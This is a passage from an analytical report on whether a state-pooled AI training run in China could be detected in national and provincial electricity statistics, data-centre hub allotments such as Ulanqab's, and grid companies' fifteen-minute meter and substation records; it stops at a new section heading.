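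Forecasts of national electricity consumption are not nearly accurate enough for an analyst to find unexplained demand by comparing them with the actual total. In July the China Electricity Council, the industry's association, which has better data than any outsider, expected consumption to grow by 5% to 6% in 2026. After ten months it had grown by 3.7%, and to reach even 5% for the year, use in November and December would have to be about 11% higher than a year earlier. If growth stays at 3.7%, the total will fall short of the bottom of the forecast range by about 135 TWh. That is equivalent to 15 GW running all year, or fifteen of the sites the analyst is looking for.

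Electricity use in the data services category varies much less for unrelated reasons. In October it was 2.6 TWh higher than a year earlier, an average increase of 3.4 GW. The following table applies the 1.8 kW per H100-equivalent and the PUE of 1.3 used earlier to several kinds of pooled run, assuming each run lasted all month and the grid companies counted all its electricity in this category.

| Pooled run | Added load | Use in October | Compared with national consumption | Compared with internet data services | Added to the category's growth rate |
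|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100-equivalents, already 75% busy, raised to 80% | 59 MW | 0.04 TWh | 0.005% | 0.4% | 0.6 points |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents at a new site | 187 MW | 0.14 TWh | 0.016% | 1.4% | 1.9 points |
| 500,000 H100-equivalents, raised from 60% to 80% | 234 MW | 0.17 TWh | 0.02% | 1.8% | 2.4 points |
| 500,000 H100-equivalents at a new site | 936 MW | 0.70 TWh | 0.08% | 7.0% | 9.5 points |
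| 1 million H100-equivalents at a new site | 1,872 MW | 1.39 TWh | 0.16% | 14% | 19 points |

Only the two largest runs stand out from ordinary variation. The category's growth rate fell by 5.4 percentage points between July and October, equal to about half a gigawatt at October's level, and an analyst could not expect to recognise anything smaller. The first three runs in the table are well below that threshold, and the two that use existing chips would be hard to distinguish from the effect of a change in the weather.

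Even a new site with 500,000 H100-equivalents would have raised October's growth rate only from 34.7% to 44.2%, still below the 45.4% that the category recorded in May. After several months of slowing growth, an analyst might notice the reversal, but a busy month for cloud companies or the opening of a few commercial sites could also cause it. The end of the training run would probably not help identify the site either, because the owners would have other work for the chips and electricity demand would stay high.

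Only a run with a million H100-equivalents at new sites would push growth well above anything in the 2026 figures, to about 54%. Such a run would need more chips than all the Ascend 910Cs Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026, and construction of the sites would probably attract attention long before the electricity figures did.

The same site would be much easier to see in the statistics of a small country. Ireland's Central Statistics Office reports that data centres used 7.66 TWh in 2025, or 23% of all metered electricity. That is an average load of 0.87 GW, so one new gigawatt would more than double it. The load in China's monthly category is about fifteen times as large.

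### One gigawatt in Inner Mongolia

Inner Mongolia's bulletin is detailed enough to repeat the test for one western province. It gives running totals for the year, so July 2024 has to come from subtraction:

$$300.96\ \text{TWh (January–July)} - 256.16\ \text{TWh (January–June)} = 44.80\ \text{TWh}.$$

The same subtraction gives 4.42 TWh for services and 1.64 TWh for households. A 1 GW site would have used 0.74 TWh in July, or 1.7% of the region's total consumption and 16.8% of its service-sector consumption. That 1.7% is about twenty times the national share in the October example.

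Growth is the better test, and takes one more step. Services grew by 15.8% in the first six months of 2024 and by 16.4% in the first seven, so their use in July 2023 was

$$\frac{22.82}{1.164} - \frac{18.40}{1.158} \approx 3.72\ \text{TWh}.$$

Electricity use in July 2024 was 0.70 TWh higher than a year earlier, an increase of 19%. A new 1 GW site in the service sector would have made the increase about 39%, which a careful reader of the bulletin would notice.

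Weather would distort the figures less in Inner Mongolia than nationally, because households use less than 4% of the region's electricity, against about 12% for China as a whole. Even a swing in household use as large as the 23.9% rise of October 2025 would amount to only 0.39 TWh, or about half a gigawatt on average, and it would be counted under households, not services.

But the actual increase in July 2024 was equivalent to 0.95 GW of average load, so ordinary growth would almost have triggered an alert set for a 1 GW rise in the region's service-sector load. Such an alert would probably go off more often now, because the region's data centres have been growing so quickly. Electricity use at Inner Mongolia's computing hub rose by an average of 66.5% a year over the last three years, according to the 国家能源局 report on AI and energy.

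The test also depends on the whole site being in one province and counted in one row. If the state divided a run of 500,000 H100-equivalents equally among eight provinces, Inner Mongolia's share of 117 MW would have added 0.09 TWh to electricity use by services in July 2024, raising its growth by about 2 percentage points. If the grid company counted the site under manufacturing, which used 29.1 TWh that month, a one-gigawatt site would have accounted for only 2.6% of that.

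### Missing figures

China has withheld or delayed economic statistics before. In October 2022, the National Bureau of Statistics postponed its figures for third-quarter economic growth during the Communist Party's national congress and published them six days late. In August 2023, it stopped publishing the youth unemployment rate, which had reached a record 21.3% in June. It resumed in January 2024 with a new series that excluded students.

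These two cases suggest that a missing figure is weak evidence of what the figure would have been. The unemployment rate was embarrassing and had been rising for months, so readers had good reason to suspect bad news. But the delayed growth figure was 3.9%, better than most economists had forecast, so officials had apparently been more concerned about the timing than the number.

Neither case involved energy, and a gap in the energy figures can be routine. January, for example, has no separate figure in any year. News reports also often leave out the data services figure, because it is one of several details that an official may or may not mention. An analyst would first have to establish that the administration had stopped publishing the figure.

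Omitting a single month would conceal little, because the running totals continue. For June 2026, subtracting the five-month total from the six-month total gives 9.1 TWh, accurate to about 70 MW of average load. To hide a month permanently, the administration would also have to drop the running total and keep the missing figures out of later growth rates, because an analyst could use those rates to calculate them.

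The government would also have little reason to hide the figure. Even a new site with 500,000 H100-equivalents, at 7% of the category, would look like commercial growth, whereas a series that suddenly disappeared would invite questions. If the data services figure disappeared while the figures for car charging and the rest of the service sector continued, that would be some evidence that officials had become more secretive about computing. It would be very weak evidence that the state had pooled chips for one training run, because officials might have other reasons for secrecy, such as keeping American export-control officials from estimating how many chips Chinese companies are running.

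## What the computing hubs were allotted and what they use

Monthly electricity tables cover whole provinces, while a pooled training run needs only a few buildings. The East Data West Computing plan narrows the search because it steers data centres into a handful of districts where officials decide which projects get land and power. If the state built a new site for a pooled run, these officials would probably allocate its land and power. But officials mostly publish what they intend to build, which can far exceed what is used. In Ulanqab, the best-documented hub city, companies have committed to more than ten times the capacity that the city's data centres use.

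### Eight hubs and ten clusters

Stokols (2025), in *Energy and AI Coordination in the 'Eastern Data Western Computing' Plan*, traces the idea to Guizhou, whose leaders began courting cloud companies in the early 2010s. In May 2021 four national agencies, including the state planning commission and the National Energy Administration, made it a national plan and named eight hubs. Four surround big cities: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao area and Chengdu-Chongqing. The others are Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, which have cool weather and plenty of wind, sun or hydropower.

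Within the hubs, the agencies marked out ten clusters, the districts where data centres are planned. They include Zhangjiakou near Beijing, Gui'an in Guizhou, Qingyang in Gansu and Zhongwei in Ningxia. Inner Mongolia's two main centres are Horinger, just south of the regional capital Hohhot, and Ulanqab, which is further east and closer to Beijing.

The agencies wanted the western hubs to do work that can wait, such as offline analysis and backup storage. Model training can wait too, since no user is waiting for a response. The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities*, a Bloomberg report, lists training among the jobs Beijing wants to move west.

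The plan allots places, permissions and infrastructure, but tenants buy their own chips. By August 2024, according to Stokols, the government had contributed 44 billion of the more than 200 billion yuan invested. In *Mapping China's inland data centers*, sinocities found that in 2024 the data centers' owners were mostly private companies in Ulanqab, state telecom operators and national banks around Hohhot, and the three state telecom operators in Zhongwei. Ownership matters here because a government could presumably commandeer a state operator's chips more easily than a private company's.

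According to *Inner Mongolia flexing green computing, AI biz strengths* (Li and Yuan, 2026), the National Data Administration counted 2.45 million petaflops of AI computing capacity in China at the end of July 2026, over 80% of it in the eight hubs. A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second, and an H100 performs about one at the 16-bit precision normally used for such counts. The total is therefore very roughly 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and a pool of 500,000 would be about a fifth of that.

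### Permits, connections and quotas

Hub officials allot five things that bear on electricity. What these record varies widely, and an outsider can't learn a particular site's load from any one of them.

| What officials allot | Do they publish it? | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Yes, for hubs, clusters and most large signings | A plan |
| Energy-use approvals | Partly | A plan, with expected consumption |
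| Grid connection capacity | Rarely for a single customer | A connection: the most a site may draw |
| Substations | Usually | Capacity for a whole district |
| Green power quotas | The rule, but seldom a site's own figures | Actual use, in arrears |

Local governments eagerly announce site agreements, often with an investment total. The announcement shows that a company and a district have agreed to build something, sometimes years before any building exists.

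Before a large project can start, officials review its projected energy use, and provinces post some of the decisions online. The Star reports that large data centres now also need national approval, a rule meant to stop speculative or duplicate building. Planners in Beijing would learn of a very large site at this step, but the consumption figure they would see is the developer's own forecast. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), which the industry ministry (MIIT) issued with five other bodies, calls for closer scrutiny of new projects in areas where tenants have filled less than half of the racks.

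A grid connection is firmer evidence, since somebody has to pay for cables and transformers. It still shows only the maximum power a site can draw, and the customer states how much capacity it wants. In *China’s AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid*, Zhao, Fan and Han explain that grid companies find it hard to plan around those requests because a data centre takes 8 to 24 months to build and a substation takes three to five years. The grid company therefore has to build for customers that have not yet arrived.

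Substations are the easiest of the five to see. The local State Grid company in Zhongwei has publicly described the 110-kilovolt substations it built for computing projects, and in Gui'an the power company had to build a 500-kilovolt substation to double the area's grid capacity. Even when a new substation clearly serves a data centre district, its capacity shows only how much power all the district's tenants together could draw.

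The green power quota is the only allotment that depends on actual consumption. New data centres in the hubs must get more than 80% of their electricity from renewable sources over a year, through direct supply, trading or certificates. For a 1 GW site running all year, that means about 7 TWh of renewable electricity. Checking compliance requires the site's total consumption, so that figure exists, but the published numbers are usually percentages. For example, Caixin Global's machine-written summary of its reporting puts Alibaba Cloud's green share in Ulanqab at 90% but gives no total.

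Approvals of renewable plants are a poor substitute. Science and Technology Daily's *内蒙古乌兰察布：绿色算力成为核心竞争力* (2026) reports that Ulanqab has approved 14 direct supply projects with 5.46 GW of wind and solar. China Youth Daily's *算力用电年均新增一千亿度以上，怎么接住？* (2026) counts only 12 such projects for computing facilities in all of China at the end of September. Unless Ulanqab approved several in early October, some of its 14 must serve factories, and the 5.46 GW overstates the capacity meant for data centres.

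### Ulanqab on paper and on the meter

Ulanqab had about 1.5 million people before the data centres came. Goldman Sachs now ranks it among the largest and fastest-growing AI computing clusters in Asia. The bank's figure of 12.5 GW is widely cited, often without its definition. According to 腾讯财经's *草原上的“Token工厂”*, it is the capacity that data centre operators and internet and AI companies had committed to by June 2026, including sites already running. The figure was 3.3 GW in July 2025.

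Ulanqab has since gone further, with 109 signed projects in mid-November that total more than 7 million racks and over 25 GW of IT load, according to Xinhua's *风光蓄势 绿算潮起* (2026). Goldman Sachs expects the data centre capacity online in all of China to rise from 28 GW in 2025 to 53 GW in 2030. Ulanqab's contracts alone would account for that whole increase, so if the forecast is right, many of them will probably add little capacity by 2030.

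| Measure of Ulanqab's data centres | Date | Size |
|---|---|---|
| IT load in signed contracts | November 2026 | over 25 GW |
| Committed capacity, running and planned | June 2026 | 12.5 GW |
| Capacity online | 2025 | about 1.2 GW |
| Capacity in use | 2025 | about 0.8 GW |
| Average load, from electricity used | January–June 2026 | 0.92 GW |

The last row comes from the city's statistics bureau. Caixin's *AI算力的乌兰察布样本* (2026) cites the bureau's figure of 4.0 TWh for the electricity use of internet data services in the first half of 2026, up 85.2%. That is an average load of about 0.92 GW, and about 8% of the 49.4 TWh the category used nationally in the same months. Because the figure covers a named category, outsiders can track this small city's load much better than they can with anything in Inner Mongolia's monthly bulletin.

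虎嗅网's *二十年前的大危机，让这个北方小城拿到了AI时代的大结果* (2026) gives a lower count of 3.267 TWh for the computing industry, up 89.5%. The 3.3 TWh that 腾讯财经 reports is evidently the same number. This count and the higher one may cover different lists of companies. They differ by 0.73 TWh, or an average of 170 MW, which is nearly the whole load of a new site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. An analyst would have to use one series throughout.

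One more 1 GW site running throughout the half-year would have used 4.34 TWh, slightly more than doubling the bureau's figure and raising year-on-year growth from 85% to about 290%. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, at 187 MW, would have raised growth to roughly 120%, a big jump but not obviously out of line for a city with 22 data centres under construction.

The test can detect a gigawatt, and it works much better in Ulanqab than in the national table. But several companies already have projects of about a gigawatt or more planned in the city. Envision, a wind turbine maker, opened a campus there on 6 August 2026 with a planned capacity of 2 GW. DeepSeek plans about 1 GW, with the first part due between late 2027 and early 2028, and ByteDance's cloud arm, Volcano Engine, has signed for a gigawatt-scale centre. If the city's figure doubles in 2027, there will be several possible commercial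 explanations.

News reports about these projects need the same care as the 12.5 GW figure. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) described the campus as completed, although Envision has finished only the first phase, and a few paragraphs later gave the 2 GW as a planned total. A reader who combined the two statements would expect a load more than twice that of all the city's data centres in the first half of the year.

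虎嗅网's *我的五线老家成了“Token之都”* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at its site, mainly for inference. The plan doesn't establish how DeepSeek will actually use the chips, because nothing about the building or its grid connection would stop the company from training on them instead.

Delivery will be slow compared with the announcements. Many projects are still going through paperwork and cannot start running before the end of 2027, according to 虎嗅网, and an Envision executive told 腾讯财经 that capacity would probably not arrive on a large scale until after 2028. The grid is part of the reason for the delay. On the lower count, data centres used about 7% of Ulanqab's electricity in the first half of 2026, which puts the whole city's average load, including its smelters, near 11 GW. The 12.5 GW of commitments would more than double that load.

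The city had about 165,000 petaflops of AI computing online in June 2026, which would draw around 360 MW at full load, well under half of the metered average. This figure assumes a PUE of 1.2 and the 1.8 kW per H100-equivalent implied by Epoch AI's estimate for the VNET campus. Older cloud and storage servers, which add few petaflops but run all day, probably use much of the rest of the metered load. Estimating the number of AI chips from the city's electricity use would therefore overcount them by a factor of two or more.

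### Horinger, Zhongwei and Qingyang

The other western clusters publish less, and each publishes something different.

Hohhot, whose data centres are mostly in Horinger, reports its computing power. 廉 (2026), writing in the statistics bureau's newspaper, reports that the city has 125,000 petaflops and a target of more than 400,000 by the end of 2026. If Horinger used as much electricity per petaflop as Ulanqab did in June, 125,000 petaflops would mean an average load of about 0.7 GW. This estimate is unreliable because the state banks and telecom operators around Hohhot run different kinds of machines from Ulanqab's tenants.

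China Daily's *Zhongwei's computing power industry enters new stage* (2026) puts the load of the city's cloud computing industry at 313.5 MW in May 2026, double the year before. The figure is probably a peak, not an average, because grid companies usually report load that way. A 1 GW site would more than quadruple that load. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would add 187 MW on average, slightly more than the roughly 157 MW by which the load grew over the previous year. An ordinary year's growth in Zhongwei is therefore enough to mask a training run of that size, but not one ten times larger.

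Supply there is growing faster than demand. The state-owned generator Datang opened a 500 MW solar plant for the cloud computing park in May and plans 1.5 GW of wind by the end of 2026. Datang only invests in the generation and, as Zhao and colleagues point out, has no role in operating the computing centre, so its power plants don't establish that a computing load much larger than 313.5 MW is coming, though one may be.

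Qingyang is the hardest of the four hubs to size. *算电协同典型示范区实践模式比较与优化路径研究* (王超, 2026) compares it with Ulanqab and describes how the city bundles the output of several green plants and supplies it directly to data centres. This doesn't show how much power the data centres use. A data centre executive told Stokols in 2024 that his company had a subsidiary in Qingyang that was probably training AI models on Nvidia chips restricted by American export controls. If so, one of the smallest hubs had a sensitive training site, and the evidence for it came from a conversation rather than a power record.

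Computing centres in the eight hubs increased their electricity use by an average of about 39.5% a year over three years, according to the 国家能源局 report on AI and energy. The rate was 33.3% in Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei and 66.5% in Inner Mongolia. The rate for the hubs as a whole is less precise than it sounds, but if these are compound rates, electricity use grew to about 4.6 times its starting level in Inner Mongolia and 2.7 times across all the hubs.

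The report as published in the press doesn't give total consumption, so converting these rates into gigawatts requires an assumption. If the hubs used only half of the 170 TWh that all computing centres used in 2025, growth of 39.5% would have added 24 TWh that year, or 2.7 GW of average load. Adding two or three one-gigawatt sites a year would therefore be routine. The true increase is probably larger, because the hubs hold much more than half of the AI capacity.

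The plan's boundaries also leave out a great deal of computing, which a search confined to the hubs would miss. Datong, an old coal city in Shanxi, lies outside the official clusters, yet Zhao and colleagues report that its computing industry used more than 6 TWh in 2025, about 40% more than the year before. That is an average load of nearly 0.7 GW and 26.2% of the local grid's load. Datong very likely used more over the whole year than Ulanqab, whose data services used 2.2 TWh in the first half of 2025.

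### Empty racks

Some of the hubs' capacity is idle. Chinese officials mostly track empty racks rather than idle servers, using the "racking rate", which is the share of racks in use.

Zhang (2026), in *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes*, reports that Ulanqab had 720,000 racks at the end of October 2026, with 460,000 (64%) in operation. That is close to Goldman Sachs's figure of 0.8 GW in use out of 1.2 GW (67%). These are "standard" racks, an accounting unit. Dividing the city's 0.92 GW by 460,000 gives 2 kW per rack, while the cooling in new AI halls there can handle 80 kW or more per cabinet.

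Utilisation varies much more elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues write that some centres reach 80% immediately while others stay at 10% to 20% for years, and that grid companies cannot plan well because they have no clear view of operations inside private data centres.

The hubs are underused for fairly ordinary reasons. Local governments had subsidies and targets to meet, and they built before customers came. Remote sites need more fibre and have fewer engineers. Bandwidth costs can also cancel out the savings on power. Training data is hard to move as well. An executive told Caixin that sending a full dataset from east to west over the network might take months, so companies sometimes transport hard drives instead. Inference for the public mostly stays near the cities because users expect quick responses. Underuse may be ending in Ulanqab, at least for Alibaba Cloud, which ran out of capacity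 there when demand jumped in late 2023.

An underused hub would suit a pooled run because it already has land, approval and a grid connection. Ulanqab had 0.4 GW of capacity online but unused in 2025. If the state installed 200,000 H100-equivalents there, they would draw about 0.35 GW on average at the city's advertised PUE of 1.2. That is about four-fifths of the amount by which the city's average load grew anyway between the first halves of 2025 and 2026 (0.42 GW). A pool of 500,000 would need more than the unused capacity.

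The low racking rates that make a hub suitable also draw scrutiny, because the 2023 action plan told officials to monitor them. If a half-empty district filled up in a month without an announced customer, it would stand out to the ministry that collects the data. Whether anyone else would notice depends on what the ministry publishes, and so far the public mostly gets round numbers from local officials.

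### The national computing network

A system that could track all the chips and send work to them would be a more direct way to pool computing, and China says it is building one. The 2023 action plan told agencies to "explore" a multi-level scheduling platform, create a single identification system for computing resources, and set up monitoring for the computing network. In August 2026, Xia Bing, deputy head of the National Data Administration, named nationwide monitoring and dispatch among the administration's priorities.

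Hohhot has a platform that monitors and schedules computing across several clouds. 廉 describes it as one of the first provincial platforms to join the national network, with links to Beijing, Wuhu and Guizhou. Ulanqab has a similar platform connected to the national supercomputing network.

Judging by their stated purpose, such platforms must at least record the type, location and availability of the machines each provider offers, and log the jobs they place. These records would be far better evidence of pooling than any electricity data, because they would link owners, machines and users. But they would cover only what owners chose to register, and a company that keeps its chips for its own models has little reason to list them.

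Demonstrations of scheduling have fallen far short of central control from Beijing. In December 2025, State Grid's Shanghai company and China Telecom simulated a local power shortage and moved inference jobs from 104 AI processors to a site in Fujian within three minutes, which cut demand on the Shanghai grid by 50 kW. Zhao and colleagues call the test historic, and it may be for grid management, but a pool of 100,000 H100-equivalents made up of Ascend 910Cs would need more than a thousand times as many chips as the test involved.

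The difference in size also matters less than the difference in the kind of job. The Shanghai test moved many independent jobs, each of which can run anywhere that has a free chip and a copy of the model. A training run is one job whose chips must keep exchanging results, so 500 spare chips in each of 200 places are not a usable cluster. Making machines from different owners work as one takes network and software work that a booking system doesn't do. 廉 himself lists utilisation and efficient scheduling across regions among the things Hohhot has yet to get right.

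The action plan encourages all parties to explore scheduling. It describes a market in which owners offer capacity, and nothing in it lets a platform take chips that their owners have not offered. But the government has other ways to make Chinese companies cooperate. For example, it could telephone several owners and order them to hand over their clusters. The platform would then serve at most as a directory, and its job log might show nothing.

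Some official wording about the hubs could be mistaken for evidence of central direction of computing. Li and Yuan write that more than 60% of Inner Mongolia's computing capacity "is currently allocated to Beijing", and 内蒙古新闻网's *云起乌兰察布，乘势！* (2026) reports that Ulanqab has taken on 75,000 petaflops of work from the capital. This probably means that companies in Beijing own or rent the machines, as they have since the hubs began. Almost every press release about the hubs uses similar wording, mostly to describe ordinary customers.

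### Rivals on the same streets

It is reasonable to watch the hubs for a pooled run. Such a run at a new site would need more power than most places in China can connect quickly. The hubs have that power, large projects there require national approval, and the state would naturally put its own project inside its own plan. On this view, the run would show up in the allocations as a very large site in a hub, with several companies' chips in or around it.

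Companies have already concentrated in Ulanqab without needing to pool their resources. Alibaba, Huawei, Apple and Kuaishou have all signed up there. 虎嗅网's *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek* (2026) adds that the city's big data bureau lists DeepSeek, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu as companies with model training projects in the city. These companies compete fiercely, but they ended up in the same few districts because they all made the same calculations.

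Ulanqab's main advantage is the price of electricity. Its data centres pay about 0.35 yuan per kWh, against 0.6 to 0.7 in Beijing. At these prices, a site drawing 1 GW all year would save between 2.2 and 3.1 billion yuan. The cold climate, with an average temperature of 4.3°C, also reduces cooling costs. A signal takes about 2.1 milliseconds to reach Beijing by fibre, and DeepSeek's engineers can travel from there by train in about two hours when something breaks.

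Ulanqab already had cold weather and cheap power when Huawei first came in 2013, but for a decade its data centres mostly did storage and backup. 虎嗅网 argues that the grid made the difference. Western Inner Mongolia's grid company is owned by the region and separate from both State Grid and Southern Grid, so the regional government can settle disputes between generators and data centres itself. That made direct supply easier to approve. This is a plausible explanation of why a gigawatt went to Ulanqab rather than to some equally cold city, and it has nothing to do with training a state model.

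Official media present the commercial decisions as a success for the state, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. Global Times, quoting industry experts, described the Envision and DeepSeek projects as proof of the country's institutional advantages. Official media would praise the same buildings in the same way if they were part of a pooled training run.

Location in a hub is therefore weak evidence. With over 80% of China's AI capacity in the hubs, most large sites will be there whoever controls them. An allotment that doesn't fit the commercial pattern would deserve more attention, such as a connection of several hundred megawatts for an unnamed tenant, or national approval for a site with no customers in a city where power isn't cheap. It would be odder still if several companies gave up space in the same district at the same time, because they are competing hard for it. Each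 of these could have an ordinary explanation, such as a bank's backup centre or a bankruptcy, but competition for cheap electricity would not routinely produce them.

A government that used chips already in place would not have to make any such allotment. China had built 42 clusters of at least 10,000 chips each by the end of 2025, according to the National Energy Administration's report. Each already has a building, an energy approval and a grid connection, so officials would not have to approve anything new if the government took over the chips for a hundred days.

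## What the grid companies can see

The government could take over a running cluster without any new permit, but the site's meters would keep sending readings to the grid company. For a large customer, those readings come every fifteen minutes and stay on file for years. They would be the best electricity evidence about a pooled training run, but they are split among three companies, and outsiders have almost no access to them.

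### Three companies and eight hubs

State Grid supplies most of the country, and its area used 8,100 TWh in 2025, according to the Beijing power exchange's annual report, *2025年电力市场年报* (北京电力交易中心, 2026). China Southern Power Grid supplies Guangdong, Guangxi, Yunnan, Guizhou and Hainan, which used over 1,700 TWh, according to *China Southern Power Grid's service area hits 1.7t kWh* (Zheng, 2026). The national total was 10,368 TWh, so roughly 500 TWh, or 5%, went to places that neither company serves.

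Most of that is presumably western Inner Mongolia, where the region's own company, Inner Mongolia Power, runs the grid, including in Ulanqab and Horinger. State Grid serves only the east of the region, where its subsidiary had a record load of 9.36 GW on 22 July 2026, according to 人民网 (2026).

| Computing hub | Main data centre sites | Grid company |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | State Grid |
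| Yangtze River Delta | Wuhu, outskirts of Shanghai | State Grid |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Chengdu, Chongqing | State Grid |
| Gansu | Qingyang | State Grid |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | State Grid |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | China Southern Power Grid |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan | China Southern Power Grid |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger, Ulanqab | Inner Mongolia Power |

An analyst who obtained all of State Grid's dispatch records would still miss three of the eight hubs, including the one that contains Ulanqab.

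The division of the grid among companies also matters inside China. If the government split a training run among Ulanqab, Gui'an and Wuhu, three companies would hold the meter records, and none of them could work out the total load from its own files. The National Energy Administration could, because all three have to report to it.

### A reading every fifteen minutes

The regional energy bureau and the North China office of the 国家能源局 issued western Inner Mongolia's market rules in December 2024. The rules require every meter used to settle market trades to store a reading at least every 15 minutes and keep the data for at least ten years. The largest users have two identical meters, so that if one fails the other can replace it. The meters set their clocks by satellite, so readings from different sites can be matched to the same quarter-hour.

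That makes 96 readings a day and 9,600 over a 100-day run. A site drawing 187 MW, the average load worked out earlier for 100,000 H100-equivalents, uses about 47 MWh in each interval. Much smaller clusters would also be easy to measure. 人民网 estimates that a cluster of 10,000 AI chips uses at least 200,000 kWh a day, or about 2 MWh per interval.

Meter readings taken every fifteen minutes are too infrequent to show the rhythm of training batches. The method that Kimpson and colleagues tested would need at least 1,800 readings in that time. Fifteen-minute readings are frequent enough to date the start and end of a new load. They would also easily record the small rise when busy chips move to a pooled run, but an engineer might not be able to tell it from the rise in a busy week. At a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, going from 75% to 80% of full load adds about 12 MW.

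The grid company gets the data quickly. If a customer's readings are still missing at midnight three days later, the metering system estimates them. If the gap is shorter than a day and there is no backup meter, it interpolates between the readings on either side. Because meters count cumulatively, the total stays right, but a short pause in the load during the gap would not show up in the record.

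The rules forbid changing the original data, and a customer who alters the readings without permission pays 1% of that month's grid electricity bill, on top of any other legal penalty. For a 1 GW site paying Ulanqab's 0.35 yuan per kWh, the charge for one month would be about 2.5 million yuan. The penalty would hardly matter in a state-directed run, because the state could leave the readings unaltered and keep them secret.

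The 15-minute requirement comes from one regional market, but something similar probably applies to most large data centres. Gansu's market also works in 15-minute intervals. National rules on metering and settlement, in effect since October 2025, aim to make practice uniform, according to LexisNexis' *Two Authorities Issue the Basic Rules for Electricity Market Metering and Settlement* (2025). In Guizhou, 贵州省能源局's *贵州省2026年电力市场化交易实施方案*, a draft plan for 2026, would put every commercial and industrial user connected at 10 kilovolts or above into the power market. Any AI data centre large enough to matter would connect at that voltage or higher.

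A customer's meter normally sits where the grid company's property ends and the customer's begins. If a data centre has solar panels on its own side of that line, the meter measures only the power the data centre takes from the grid. The account is also in the name of whoever signed the supply contract, who may not be the user of the chips. At the VNET campus in Ulanqab, the customer is presumably VNET, even if ByteDance owns the machines. A state programme that rented halls from several data centre companies might not appear in the grid companies' customer files.

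The grid companies are beginning to get data from inside data centres. In August 2026 China Southern Power Grid's carbon services arm and the telecom operator Guangdong Telecom launched a system that combines grid consumption data with the data centres' own metering, according to Sxcoal's *China Southern Power Grid, Guangdong Telecom launch data center power-carbon metering project* (2026). One purpose is to calculate each site's PUE, which could help an engineer tell whether a change in electricity use came from computing or the weather. The system would still not identify the computing job or who ordered it.

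### Substations, load curves and tie lines

Dispatch engineers work with measurements from substations and power lines more than with customer meters. Control systems for high-voltage grids typically refresh these measurements every few seconds. How much engineers can infer from a substation's load depends on what the substation supplies. In a city it might serve offices, flats and a metro line, but in a data centre district nearly all of its load may be computing.

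王, 许 and 刘 (2026) report that the Guangdong grid company spent over 650 million yuan on three main substations that support 22 computing projects in the Shaoguan cluster. When finished, the projects will have about 180,000 petaflops of AI computing and, on the power assumptions used earlier, would draw about 340 MW on average. Engineers at the three substations could follow the growth of the whole cluster without looking at customer records.

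Finding one building's load from substation records would be harder. Shaoguan's data centres can draw power from two substations over physically separate lines, and they switch automatically if one fails. A sudden fall in load at one substation might therefore only mean that a site had switched to the other, so an analyst would need both substations' records to avoid mistaking a fault for the end of a training run.

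The dispatch centre adds these measurements up into a load curve for the whole province or region. The public mostly sees single points from this curve, usually records. Xinhua's *Power grid's summer peak signals upgraded economic structure in south China* (2026) reports that China Southern Power Grid's load reached a new peak at 8:21 p.m. on 25 May 2026. It exceeded the old peak by 1.83 GW, almost the load of a million H100-equivalents at new sites. A manager at the company attributed the new peak to early heat, busy factories and household demand.

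Shanghai publishes a little more, once a year. 上海市经济信息化委's *上海电力供应环境可持续性关键绩效指标报告（2025 年度）* (2026) gives a summer peak of 42.16 GW in 2025, a winter peak of 33.23 GW and a largest gap between peak and trough of 17.15 GW. A training run would barely affect that gap, because its steady load would raise the peak and the trough by about the same amount. The summer peak rose by about 1.9 GW over the year, but Shanghai also had 27 hot days in a row that August. A constant new load would be easier to see in demand before dawn, when people use less air conditioning, but the report doesn't give those figures.

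Dispatch centres also record the flow on every line between provinces. Shanghai got 48% of its electricity from outside the city in 2025, with a maximum inflow of 22.01 GW. If a large data centre opened there, local plants would have to generate more or the city would have to import more. In a province that exports power, such as Inner Mongolia, the new load might appear only as a fall in exports. A change in wind output or a cut in another province's orders would have the same effect, so these flows are most useful for checking a load that an analyst has already found by other means.

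### The companies' own lists of data centres

The grid companies sort customers by industry for the published statistics, but they can group them differently in their own work. To get a figure for computing, they can pick out the relevant accounts and add up their electricity use.

SMM's *Zhejiang's Q1 2026 Computing Center Electricity Consumption Surges 26.43% YoY* (2026) reports a figure from State Grid's Zhejiang company: the province's computing centres used 1.529 TWh in the first quarter. That is an average load of 708 MW, about 150 MW more than a year earlier. A new site with 100,000 H100-equivalents running all quarter would have raised the growth rate from 26% to about 60%, which anyone following the series would notice. In the national category, the same site would have added less than two percentage points to growth in October.

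The definition matters as much here as it did in Ulanqab. A month earlier, State Grid Zhejiang had reported that the computing industry's electricity use grew by more than 50%. The two rates may cover different periods or different lists of sites. Without knowing which, an analyst couldn't tell whether a jump from 26% to 60% reflected faster growth or a new definition. The company also estimated that computing made up nearly 15% of the load in parts of Yuhang, a district of Hangzhou with large Alibaba Cloud sites, so it evidently tracks computing in areas much smaller than the province.

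According to press coverage of the 国家能源局 computing figures, Guangdong's 307 data centres used 18.48% more electricity in the first four months of 2026 than a year earlier. The coverage doesn't give the total, so the increase can't be converted into megawatts. Someone, presumably the grid company, must also have a list of the 307 sites and their readings for both years. If the state reassigned chips at several of them, that list would be the natural place to look for sites whose load changed on the same day.

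The same coverage shows how fast the companies can produce such figures. Shenzhen's data centres used 273 GWh from 1 to 27 May 2026, 20.12% more than a year earlier. The press reported this by the end of the month, well before the national figure for May came out. The data centres' average load was about 421 MW, and a new site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have raised the year-on-year growth to about 73%. In one district, Guangming, use rose 85.31%, but the coverage again left out the total.

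Grid companies sometimes name individual customers. Hainan's half-year figures, which 人民网 also carried, include a 45.86% rise in electricity use at the province's main port operator. This figure, like the one for Huawei Cloud's data centre in Gui'an, was published because it was good publicity about growth. The companies choose which customers to publicise, so a company that the government had told to keep quiet about one data centre could easily publicise a different customer.

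### Who may read the records

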